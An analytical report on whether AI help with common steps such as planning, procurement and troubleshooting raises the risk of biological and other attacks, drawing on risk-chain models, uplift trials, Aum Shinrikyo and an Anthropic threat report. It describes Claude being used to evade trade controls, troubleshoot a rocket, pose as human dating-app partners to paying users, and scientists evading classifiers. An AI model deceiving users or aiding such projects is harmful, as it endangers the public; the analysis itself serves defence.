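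She also doubts that people who know the peaceful uses of biological agents thoroughly could easily turn that knowledge into weapons expertise, according to George Mason University's (2024) summary of her view. This seems to conflict with Batalis's finding that attackers and ordinary scientists draw on much of the same science, but both can be right under the theory of shared rules. A vaccine company scientist would bring useful skills to the parts that vaccine work and weapons work have in common, but would be a beginner at the rest.

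These histories are limited evidence. They cover large, secretive state programmes, where poor management could ruin good science. A small group might avoid some of those problems, but it would lack the state's resources. Historians also have few cases to compare. And know-how was never the only requirement. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, lists what a country needs for nuclear weapons, including money, processing plants and institutions able to manage a large construction project. Many civilian industries teach people to manage such projects.

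### Have better tools made the know-how explicit?

Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument say it is out of date because manufacturers have built much of the old skill into kits, instruments and software, so a beginner can now buy what an earlier scientist spent years learning. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (Adalja, 2015) calls this the "standard narrative" about biological weapons. Adalja had often presented it in lectures himself, but he says an attacker would still need a lot of tacit knowledge. He also recalls that a US commission relied on the narrative in 2008 when it predicted an attack by 2013, most likely a biological one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed, although that may only mean that few people tried.

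According to an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, the record of weapons programmes and recent scientific projects suggests that building up tacit knowledge and fitting together different specialists' work were harder problems than getting access to technology. Yet since the 1980s, people have said of one new technology after another, from DNA synthesis to AI, that it removes the need for expertise.

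Much of this disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the word "tacit". According to Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, Spinardi and MacKenzie define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". Some of it just hasn't been written down, and better manuals, videos and AI advice can convey much of that. Some of it can't be put into words, such as how Polanyi's cyclist keeps his balance, and better manuals won't help much in teaching it.

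Tools can also make a skill unnecessary without making it explicit. A bread machine lets people bake without learning to knead, but when a loaf comes out flat, the machine's owner knows less about what went wrong than someone who has always kneaded by hand. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answers the critics by arguing that new tools, including AI, create new problems, and that solving them takes new expertise.

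Her answer was stronger before AI models became good at diagnosing failures from a written description. On at least one test, they now do this better than most experts. A beginner whose kit has failed can now ask for help at the point where, under the old argument, he would be expected to get stuck. But this helps one person with a well-described problem, and the historical programmes had at least as much trouble getting groups to share what they knew. Those programmes all predate such models, so while they are good evidence about how people learn from documents and colleagues, they are poor evidence about what people can do with a capable model's help.

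### What people take with them

For people working without such help, the habits that carry over best are those that apply in nearly every project, such as putting tasks in order, allowing for delays, writing down what they changed and testing one explanation at a time. No study described here directly measured whether planning or record-keeping transfers, so the case for those two rests on the theory of shared rules and on everyday experience. There is evidence that people can learn systematic fault-finding in a classroom, and that it does little for those who don't understand what they are trying to fix.

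Knowledge of how a particular system behaves carries over poorly, as do the feel for a material, familiarity with local conditions, and the working habits of a team. The Dutch engineers, the Florida burglars and the Soviet specialists had to have these things, or get them from someone else, before more general advice helped them much.

General habits are also widespread. Any competent engineer, nurse or office manager already has most of them, so an attacker with a professional background would gain little from more instruction in them. The person who would gain most is probably someone who knows a system well but works on it unsystematically. For everyone else, much of the value of a general method depends on whether they can also get the specific knowledge needed to apply it.

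## Are the common steps what stops people who intend harm?

Troubleshooting is the common step most likely to stop people who intend harm, though the evidence for this is indirect. A lack of general skill at planning and purchasing probably stops fewer people, at least among groups with money. Researchers have evidence from mathematical models, a very small number of historical cases, and trials in which volunteers attempt parts of a dangerous task with and without an AI model.

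### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, model a biological attack as a chain of steps, all of which an actor must complete, and multiply the chances of completing each one. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies the model to AI and lists six steps: forming the intention, planning, getting biological data, making the agent, testing it and releasing it.

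Suppose a project has five steps and someone has a 0.3 chance of passing each. The chance of passing all five is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.00243

or about 1 in 400. Help that doubles the chance at one step doubles the total, to 0.00486. Help that doubles the chance at every step multiplies the total by 2⁵, or 32, which brings it to about 1 in 13.

Raising the chance of success at each of five steps from 0.3 to 0.36 multiplies the overall chance by about 2.5, which is more than doubling the chance at a single step achieves. Help with common steps is therefore a concern even when it is modest, because an assistant that is slightly useful at every step can add more danger than one that is excellent at a single task. This argument is strongest when the steps are about equally hard.

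Sandberg and Nelson also asked who would be likely to succeed. They assumed that powerful actors (roughly, those with more skill and resources) are much rarer than weak ones, and that the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 0.1 chance of passing each step, and one strong actor has a 0.9 chance. If the project has one step, we should expect 100 successes from the weak actors and 0.9 from the strong one. With three steps, the expected successes are 1 and 0.73. With five, they are 0.01 and 0.59, so nearly all the danger comes from the strong actor.

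Sandberg and Nelson conclude that any attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely source if the number of steps falls. For a weak actor in the example, removing one step multiplies the chance of success by ten. A product that does a whole step for its user may therefore matter more than advice that makes every step a little easier.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* models the steps an actor must complete and shows that, when they differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Its illustrative ratings treat success as likely at the first three steps, unlikely at making and testing the agent, and in between for release. If these ratings are roughly right, a chatbot that improves planning helps with something that was seldom the obstacle. However, the ratings are expert guesses, because nobody has the data to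 put numbers on the steps.

In *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, Montague (2023) argues that for new agents that spread by themselves, one kind of testing is at least tens of thousands of times harder than the steps before it. He thinks neither biotechnology nor AI can make this testing much easier, because it depends on real-world data. He concludes that only an actor with large resources could attempt it, so governments should look for big secret programmes instead of restricting what everybody can do. He reasons from general principles, without measurements to support those ratios, and his argument does not cover attacks with known agents. He also says Sandberg and Nelson found that weak actors pose most of the danger, but their abstract reports the opposite.

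### When the same people pass every step

The five-step example assumes that the steps are independent, so that someone who passes one is no more likely to pass the next. This is doubtful, because someone who is careful and well trained at one step probably is at others too. Sandberg and Nelson partly allow for this, since a powerful actor in their model does better at every step.

Multiplying the chances of passing each step can give the right overall chance of success if each one is the chance for an attacker who has already passed all the earlier steps. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) defines them this way in its model of computer intrusions. Multiplying can give the wrong answer when researchers use pass rates measured among everyone who might try a step.

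Suppose three people in ten are skilled and pass every step, while the other seven fail every step. Testing each step separately would show a pass rate of 0.3, but three in ten people would also complete the whole project, far more than if passing one step had no bearing on passing the others.

| | Everyone has a 0.3 chance at each step | 30% of people pass every step and 70% fail every step |
|---|---|---|
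| No help | 0.243% succeed | 30% succeed |
| Help doubles the pass rate at one step | 0.486% succeed | 30% succeed |
| Help doubles the pass rate at all five steps | 7.8% succeed | Up to 60% succeed |

The danger in the right-hand column starts over 120 times greater, and help changes it much less. Help with one step does not increase it, because an unskilled person who gets past that step fails at the next. Help with every step can at most double the total danger, and only if it gets the same people through all of them.

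Real populations are presumably somewhere in between. If a tenth of people have a 0.9 chance at each step and the rest have about 0.23, the average is still 0.3, but about 6% of people now succeed, nearly all of them from the skilled tenth. Doubling the others' chances at every step adds about two percentage points to the success rate, while making the skilled tenth perfect adds about four. A trial that recruited only beginners would miss most of the added danger.

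This complicates the case for restricting a common core of know-how. If such a core exists and transfers well between tasks, a person who gains it might go from failing at every task to succeeding at every task, a bigger change than any in the left-hand column. But the main danger would come from people who already had it, and withholding advice from them would make little difference.

Treating each step as either passed or failed is also a simplification. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) points out that in some intrusions, gathering information and resources arguably cannot fail. But the quality of what the attacker gathers varies a great deal and affects the chance of later success. An attacker might therefore still benefit from doing better at a step that everyone passes, and a model that records only passes and failures would not capture that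 benefit.

### Do the hard steps stay the same?

Even within computer intrusion, the hard steps seem to differ between kinds of attack. For one of their models, Anterola and colleagues took the probabilities for each phase from a study of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The ransomware researchers expected AI to help most with getting into a network and running code there. When other researchers set AI agents loose on a simulated corporate network, the agents got stuck mainly on moving between machines and getting data out. Changing the model's assumptions about those two phases alone raised the overall chance of success from about 5% to about 12%. Neither phase is a common step of the kind that also turns up in biology or street crime.

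The simulated attack has 32 steps, and the agents worked without human help. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack in ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April, averaged 22 steps and finished twice in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released the same month, finished six times in ten. An attacker who needs all 32 steps gains nothing from completing half of them, but within about two months the models went from never finishing to finishing more than half the time. Ten attempts per model is a small sample, but policymakers who waited for complete successes before reacting would have had very little warning.

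For ordinary online crime, difficulty may not be the main limit at all. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm as

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

A fraudster who already succeeds fairly often gains more from making ten times as many attempts than from improving each one. One group of researchers estimated that about 73% of the harm AI adds in cybercrime comes from commonplace offences such as phishing, though they say this split reflects their own modelling choices. Help with writing messages or organising work could increase that kind of harm without removing any bottleneck. The researchers judged the public evidence on biological attacks too thin to support a numerical threshold.

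### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive known biological weapons programme outside a state, but it failed. Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011) investigated why in *Aum Shinrikyo*, by interviewing former leaders of the cult and exchanging letters with them. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led the project for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

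In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that project, writes that the cult most likely failed at procurement. It seems never to have obtained an agent that could do harm. Bleek thinks production and delivery would probably have stopped it anyway, and he calls delivery the second great hurdle for such groups.

Aum was stopped at procurement, which is a common step by its label, even though the cult was rather good at acquiring things. It had millions of dollars to spend on weapons, controlled about two dozen properties, and bought rifles and a military helicopter from the former Soviet Union. Yet it failed to get the one thing its biological programme needed. The cult already had general skill at procurement, so the bottleneck was in the details of procuring that one thing.

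The cult's chemical weapons programme had the same leaders, money and need for secrecy as its failed biological programme, yet it produced the nerve agent that the cult released in 1994 and 1995. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) puts the toll of those two attacks at 20 dead and thousands ill. If poor planning, fundraising or secrecy had held the cult back, both programmes should have failed. Danzig attributed the difference partly to practical experience, saying that biological work requires "a hands-on feel". The comparison is imperfect because procurement was also easier for the chemical programme, but it suggests that know-how specific to biology mattered more than anything the two programmes had in common.

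The need for concealment delayed Aum mainly because the cult feared getting caught, not because it lacked skill at hiding. The Japanese police were, in the report's words, "remarkably lax", but their occasional actions still frightened the cult into shelving its weapons programmes several times. Fear of leaving a trail also deterred it from using the ordinary suppliers that a legitimate laboratory would use. Better advice about planning or purchasing would not have removed the risk of getting caught. A government that wants to keep this obstacle in place needs investigators and records, and an AI developer can contribute only a little.

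The case that common steps are what stops people who intend harm is strongest for troubleshooting. Aum Shinrikyo kept returning to biological weapons after its failures and tried to correct its mistakes, but it never worked out what was wrong. Its senior members ran the projects themselves and often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's leader, Shoko Asahara. An AI model outside his authority might have given a more honest diagnosis than his followers did. But it would have had to rely on their accounts, and correcting one fault would have left several others.

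Bleek describes Aum's failure as overdetermined, meaning that several of its causes would each have been enough alone. Aum's chances were close to zero at more than one step in the chain, so there was no single bottleneck, and help with any one of those steps would have achieved almost nothing. State programmes with far more expertise also struggled at several points. Bleek warns against generalising from such a strange group, and the next one may be less inept. But by his count, only one other non-state group or person is known to have tried to make and spread a biological weapon through the air, so there are hardly any other cases to study.

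### Trials on paper

Trials, unlike historical cases, let researchers vary the help that people get. OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4 included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. With the model, average accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. The results hinted that experts might gain more than beginners, but GPT-4 is now so far behind current models that the trial is mainly of historical interest.

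Companies were slow to repeat the exercise. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025) listed a trial with human participants for only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. "Acquiring" meant the whole route to a weapon, so the trial did not test procurement as a common step.

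A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found big gains. It gave 57 biology novices difficult problems from eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with several AI models and working with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could program, and most did one long task under one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

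Zhang and colleagues found that novices' average accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to a little over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. This is a large effect, though smaller than their report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, which is larger than the ratio of accuracies. On three of the four sets with experts' scores, the novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet.

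The exception among the eight sets was a long virology problem, on which novices scored 58% without AI and 53% with it, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect this removed the task AI would have helped with most, finding the right source. If so, part of the general gain came from AI's help in finding sources. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this problem, so the result may not be reliable.

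Zhang and colleagues also had an AI system analyse the participants' written responses. It found that access to AI increased the correction of major errors by about 37 percentage points, but made no clear difference to how much participants researched or explained things independently. Zhang and colleagues conclude that correcting errors may explain the improvement better than gathering information does. However, only 12% of participants rated finding errors as the most useful kind of help.

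### Tests of troubleshooting

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems that virologists face in the laboratory. It is harder than an ordinary multiple-choice test because a person must pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten. Random guesses on a question with five statements would be right about 3% of the time.

Novices with the internet scored 5.1%, not far above guessing, while experts scored 22.2% and novices with AI scored 27.7%. According to Zhang and colleagues, the best model in 2025 did better than 94% of the expert virologists, even on questions from their own specialties. Models have continued to improve. *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety tests, reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.4% working alone, up from 48.3% for Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra also did better than strong experts on OpenAI's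 troubleshooting questions.

These scores show that models can diagnose a problem that an expert has described, but describing the problem can be harder than diagnosing it. A beginner whose experiment failed may not know which details matter, and may leave out the one needed for the diagnosis. Even good troubleshooting advice helps only someone who can describe what went wrong and carry out the fix.

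### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such help works with real equipment. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted five tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

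The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it can't rule out a useful effect.

Hong and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI lowering people's chances of success by about a quarter and with AI more than doubling them. Because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, it deserves less weight than the main result.

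The estimates also allow a rough check on whether gains compound along the chain. If three tasks were independent and AI multiplied the chance of success at each by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of completing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9. The same statistical model estimated the actual gain for the three central tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The check is rough because 1.42 is a prediction for another task of the same kind, not an average of those three. But the estimates show no sign of the compounding that makes general help look so dangerous in the five-step example.

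AI did help people start the tasks and get further in them. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 stages, and the group with AI was ahead at 21 of them. With more than eight weeks, having more people reach the late stages could lead to more successes. Attackers might well have longer, but few would have a fully equipped laboratory.

Results from two of the tasks suggest why early progress didn't lead to success. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, against 55.3% without it, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. In a task that required choosing the right pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong answers. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely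 to request the right ones. They got through the general part of the step faster but lacked the specific knowledge needed to choose correctly.

The researchers had expected beginners to find growing cells hard, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Evidently, people can learn some of what scholars have called tacit knowledge from videos.

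Hong and colleagues chose their AI models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test. Models of this kind had outscored most virologists at troubleshooting on paper, but they did little to help beginners finish. Either something other than troubleshooting stopped the beginners, or they couldn't use a model that was good at it. Hong and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, since novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which also suggests that a lack of advice was not what held them back.

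The trial did not test procurement or concealment, because the participants had a stocked laboratory and nothing to hide. They also did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A real attacker might find these omitted parts easy, or might fail because of them.

### Experts and newer models

If skilled people account for most of the danger, trials with experts should matter more than trials with novices. Anthropic included two trials with experts in its 2026 system card for Mythos Preview. In one, participants tried to write a complete virology protocol (a detailed plan for laboratory work), and in the other they planned for a catastrophic biological scenario. The participants had doctorate-level training in biology but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, another part of the same online summary.

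Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. These figures measure progress between models, not uplift over the internet. If a single critical failure makes the whole protocol fail, going from six or seven to four still leaves a protocol that fails. The next few corrections could matter far more than the last few did, because they could remove the remaining critical failures.

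In the catastrophic scenario trial, graders found no plan that the model had both greatly improved and made credible. The weaknesses listed in the summary have more to do with judgement than with missing facts. The model tended to favour complicated approaches over practical ones, and it could not distinguish workable ideas from unworkable ones well enough to replace an expert. Choosing between plans is one of the most common steps, and in this trial the human experts had to supply that skill themselves.

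Anthropic has since released stronger models. It judged that Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers and was harder to place below its threshold for novel weapons than earlier models. For Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* urges the company to run more evaluations with human participants. The novices in the two large trials mostly used models from the first half of 2025, so their results are better evidence of what beginners find difficult than of how much a current model would help them.

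### Why few trials isolate one step

All of these trials compare people who could ask an AI model about anything with people who had a weaker model or none. When the first group does better, the result doesn't show whether advice on common steps or knowledge of the particular task made the difference. A trial could separate the two by giving one group advice on common steps, a second group help with the particular task, a third group both and a fourth group neither. The task could be a harmless one of similar difficulty.

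The obstacle to such an experiment is the number of participants it would need. Suppose 5% of people succeed without help and researchers want to know whether one kind of help raises this to 10%. By the usual sample-size formula, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 430 people in each group. Four groups would need more than 1,700 people, about eleven times as many as Hong and colleagues had in their laboratory for eight weeks. An experiment on a task that half of all beginners can finish would need far fewer participants, but such a task would hardly be a bottleneck.

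## Can a harmful request for a common step be told from an ordinary one?

A harmful request for a common step usually can't be told from an ordinary one by the request alone. People who want to know why a test failed, or what a supplier charges, ask in much the same words whatever their project is. Signs of a harmful project tend to be elsewhere in the conversation or in facts about the person. The best public evidence is Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, which describes people using its Claude models for weapons, fraud and sensitive biology. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, and says they aren't typical misuse. They also include only projects that it noticed, so they probably make harmful purposes look easier to recognise than they are.

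### Ordinary requests in harmful projects

A self-described procurement manager at a design bureau in Moscow used Claude to help buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Claude looked up suppliers, wrote requests for quotes and drafted tender documents. Much of this was work that a purchasing clerk does in any large company. Anthropic thinks the customers were probably the Russian government and its defence industry. Anthropic also says such buying is particularly hard to identify because each request seems "individually mundane".

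Elsewhere in the account, Claude helped write briefings for a director in which the manager described the purchases as a way round European trade controls. Some orders cited contracts with Russian defence customers. For others, Anthropic could not confirm the final customer, and one job in the account was building a hospital for a unit of the Russian National Guard. A classifier that judged each request for a quote separately would have seen almost no evidence of the evasion, while someone who read the whole account would have found something close to a confession, which a more discreet buyer would not have written.

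The troubleshooting case comes from northern Yemen, where a group used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon. Its safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group had hidden what its software was for. A question about a failed flight that doesn't name the product could come from a student rocketry club or a company that makes survey drones, and the timing of this one was a clue only for someone who already knew what the group had launched.

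Reading everything in an account does not always reveal a harmful purpose either. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team of Russian freelancers who were writing software for armed drones, and eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work. In another case, someone preparing a proposal for a Chinese naval weapon posed as a manufacturer in the American defence sector. They had Claude play a hostile reviewer and revised the proposal after each round of criticism, as any careful bidder might.

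Sometimes the harm is not visible in any single conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, and in two weeks Claude played over 4,700 invented people who chatted with at least 25,000 real ones. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. The users did not know the characters were invented, and they were paying to talk to them, but Anthropic says that neither the deception nor the charging was visible in any exchange.

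### Five biology cases

In those cases the purpose became fairly clear once investigators had the wider picture, but in biology it often remained unclear. Anthropic describes five projects by working scientists and writes, "We do not assert that they intended harm". It withholds the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could endanger them.

Three of the projects concerned viruses. One scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that would make a virus more dangerous but could also lead to better vaccines. The classifier blocked the request. Anthropic investigated further because of the application's content together with the plan for a military research institute to host the work. Another scientist, who seemed to belong to a credible institution, exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers blocked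 the riskiest work on stronger models, which left the scientist with the company's weakest ones. Anthropic judges that most of the help was clerical.

For the remaining virus project, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour, including the main hypothesis and experimental design. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus, although the findings would be equally useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen the trait under study. More than a dozen unrelated customers shared the account, so its history was weak evidence about any one of them.

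The last two projects concerned toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. Both scientists described largely medical aims, and one was looking for new painkillers and antidepressants. The classifier let most of this work proceed, which Anthropic says was "by design". It had built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, whereas these were specialists working on new compounds. One of the scientists told Claude to keep the identity of some substances vague in progress reports. This could be concealment, but scientists also withhold details of unpublished work from rivals.

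Many specialists share that design's focus on novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, who said that AI's chief threat was making weapons easier for less-skilled actors and states. But if most of the danger comes from skilled people, as Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests, a classifier aimed at novices misses much of it. Skilled attackers are hard to detect because their questions look like professional work.

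Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work, so a classifier cannot both allow the benefits and prevent the harm. This is its main argument for offering the most advanced biological help only to trusted users. The company also notes that people who openly state a malicious aim are often unsophisticated, so a safeguard based on stated intent works best against those least likely to succeed.

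Even an honest answer about purpose can be wrong. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of researchers, and most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. If one of them had asked an AI model for help, they could have described the work sincerely and still misled the model.

In the two toxin cases, Anthropic banned the accounts because the scientists were using Claude from countries where the company does not offer it, so it did not need to decide what they intended. A rule about users' location is much easier to enforce than one about their intent, but it also shuts out scientists in those countries who have done nothing wrong beyond trying to get around the block.

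### A less alarming reading

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, who is wary of reading too much into the biology cases. He says the pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". He doesn't take a military institute's involvement as proof of a weapons programme either, since the American military also funds research on diseases that threaten its troops.

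To decide whether a project belonged to a weapons programme, Koblentz would look at what the scientist had published, who funded the work, what the institution was connected to, and whether there was other evidence that the country had such a programme. An AI company may see some of this information in a conversation, but most of it is elsewhere.

The attempts to get around Anthropic's restrictions are also ambiguous. Koblentz told Gounder that they might reflect a desire for secrecy, which can be a sign of a weapons programme, or might come from scientists who wanted the best tools for their research and careers. An AI and biosecurity expert who asked not to be named said the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers seeking help that their American and European colleagues already had.

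Other experts were more alarmed, including Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence who read the report before its release. He told The New York Times that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic's own claim is weaker, as Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, said only that it was concerning that a military institution was doing such research. Weber may have reasons that he cannot publish. The published evidence better supports Koblentz's reading, but it does not show that the work was innocent.

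In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, David Stiefel, who works on biological policy, advises readers neither to dismiss the findings nor to overreact. He also thinks the report ends the debate about whether anyone would try to misuse AI. That is fair for the rocket builders and the dating apps, but five projects whose purpose nobody could establish do not settle the question for biological weapons.

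Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity connected with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, even though the company had chosen this group because it was suspicious.

### Why most alarms would be false

Among the general public, the share of requests that are harmful must be far smaller. This creates a problem for any classifier, including a good one. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests for help with troubleshooting, and 10 of them come from people who intend harm. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Now suppose the developer applies the same classifier only to 10,000 requests on one narrow, hazardous subject, and that all 10 harmful requests are among them. (All these numbers are invented.)

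| | All troubleshooting | One hazardous subject |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful requests | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests flagged, on average | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless requests flagged | about 10,000 | about 100 |
| Flags that are true | about 1 in 1,050 | about 1 in 12 |

The classifier is equally accurate in both columns. Only the base rate has changed. In general,

share of flags that are true = (b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

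where b is the base rate, s is the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and f is the share of harmless requests that it flags by mistake. When harmful requests are very rare, b × s is tiny and the false alarms swamp everything else.

If a reviewer spent five minutes on each flag, the flags in the left-hand column would take over 800 hours and those in the right-hand column about nine. A reviewer who had just dismissed a thousand false flags might well dismiss the correct one too. For half the flags on general troubleshooting to be correct, the classifier would have to wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 105,000, instead of one in 100.

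Elections provide a real base rate to compare with the invented one. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from a single week. About 0.002% of them, or 1 in 50,000, included a request that broke Anthropic's rules on election integrity. About 0.51% were about elections or voting. If all the violations were in that group, about 1 in 255 election conversations contained one, nearly 200 times the overall rate. The imaginary classifier would be right about once in 530 flags if applied to all conversations, and about once in four if applied only to election conversations. These figures are rough, because 0.002% of 250,000 is five conversations, and they omit any violations the analysis failed to recognise.

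The example of the hazardous subject assumes that every harmful request names the subject. If only two of the ten did, the classifier would raise about 100 false alarms to catch those two, so about 1 flag in 54 would be true. It would never examine the other eight. The group in Yemen hid what its software was for, so the classifier would not have examined its requests either.

The assumed accuracy is also generous. On a hazardous subject, innocent specialists ask questions much like an attacker's, so the classifier would probably flag more than 1% of their questions. Probably no classifier could catch 95% of harmful requests for common steps from their wording. If harmful and harmless requests look the same, the classifier flags both at the same rate, and a flagged request is no more likely to be harmful than one picked at random. In the example, only 1 in 100,000 flagged requests would be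 harmful.

Assessing all of a person's requests together, instead of one at a time, can help, because a person with a harmful project usually has to ask many questions. If a classifier has a 30% chance of catching each harmful request, it has an 83% chance of catching at least one of five such requests. But ordinary people also ask many questions. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 of them has a 63% chance of being flagged at least once. Both results assume that the classifier's errors are independent. So the developer would have to wait for several flags, or look for a pattern, before acting against anyone.

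A second check on the flagged requests can remove most of the false alarms if it uses different information. Suppose a check with the same error rates uses information about the flagged person's account and institution. It would leave about nine true flags and 100 false ones, which is again about 1 in 12. A second classifier that read the same words would help much less, because it would probably flag many of the same innocent questions. This is one reason Anthropic wants signals about accounts and institutions. Its investigation of the grant application for the military institute, for example, began with a blocked request and then used facts about the people behind it.

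The 10 is the hardest number to obtain, because to count the harmful requests for a common step, a developer would need to recognise them, which is the problem the classifier was meant to solve.

### One answer for everyone who might ask

A developer can also choose an answer that is acceptable for everyone who might be asking, without trying to work out who is. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, includes such a rule. Claude should imagine that many different people have sent the same message and look for the best response to all of them. Because so many people write to Claude, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices".

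Anthropic gives the example of someone asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. If 1,000 people asked this, most would be curious or worried about safety. The information is easy to find, so Claude can tell them what not to mix and why. It should be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed instructions for making such a gas at home, even if those are available elsewhere.

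Whether Claude should help depends on the possible harm and benefit as well as the share of senders who intend harm. Anthropic writes that some tasks may be so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million could use them to harm others. It says Claude can help with other tasks even if most senders intend harm, because the tasks could do little damage or would greatly benefit the remaining senders. Claude should also consider how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and how much difference Claude's answer would make.

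This approach takes into account that Claude usually can't check what people say about themselves. Anthropic says that an unverified reason can still make an innocent explanation more or less likely. That is true only if honest and dishonest people give the reason at different rates, and dishonest people may give it more often. If four in ten real researchers mention their institute and eight in ten impostors do, mentioning one doubles the odds that the sender is an impostor. For the gravest harms, Anthropic wants Claude to ignore such claims. It should not give serious help towards a biological weapon even to someone who is probably doing vaccine research.

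The rule is harder to apply to a common step that is almost always harmless but could, very rarely, contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gives no formula, but one simple version of the comparison is to answer if

lives saved by answering > harmful senders × q × lives lost in a catastrophe

where q is the amount by which an answer raises one harmful sender's chance of causing the catastrophe. Take the million troubleshooting requests again, with ten harmful senders. Suppose that answering all of them saves one life, through better medicines and safer machines, and that a successful attack would kill a million people. Answering is then the better policy only if q is below 1 in 10 million. If answering saves 100 lives, q must be below 1 in 100,000.

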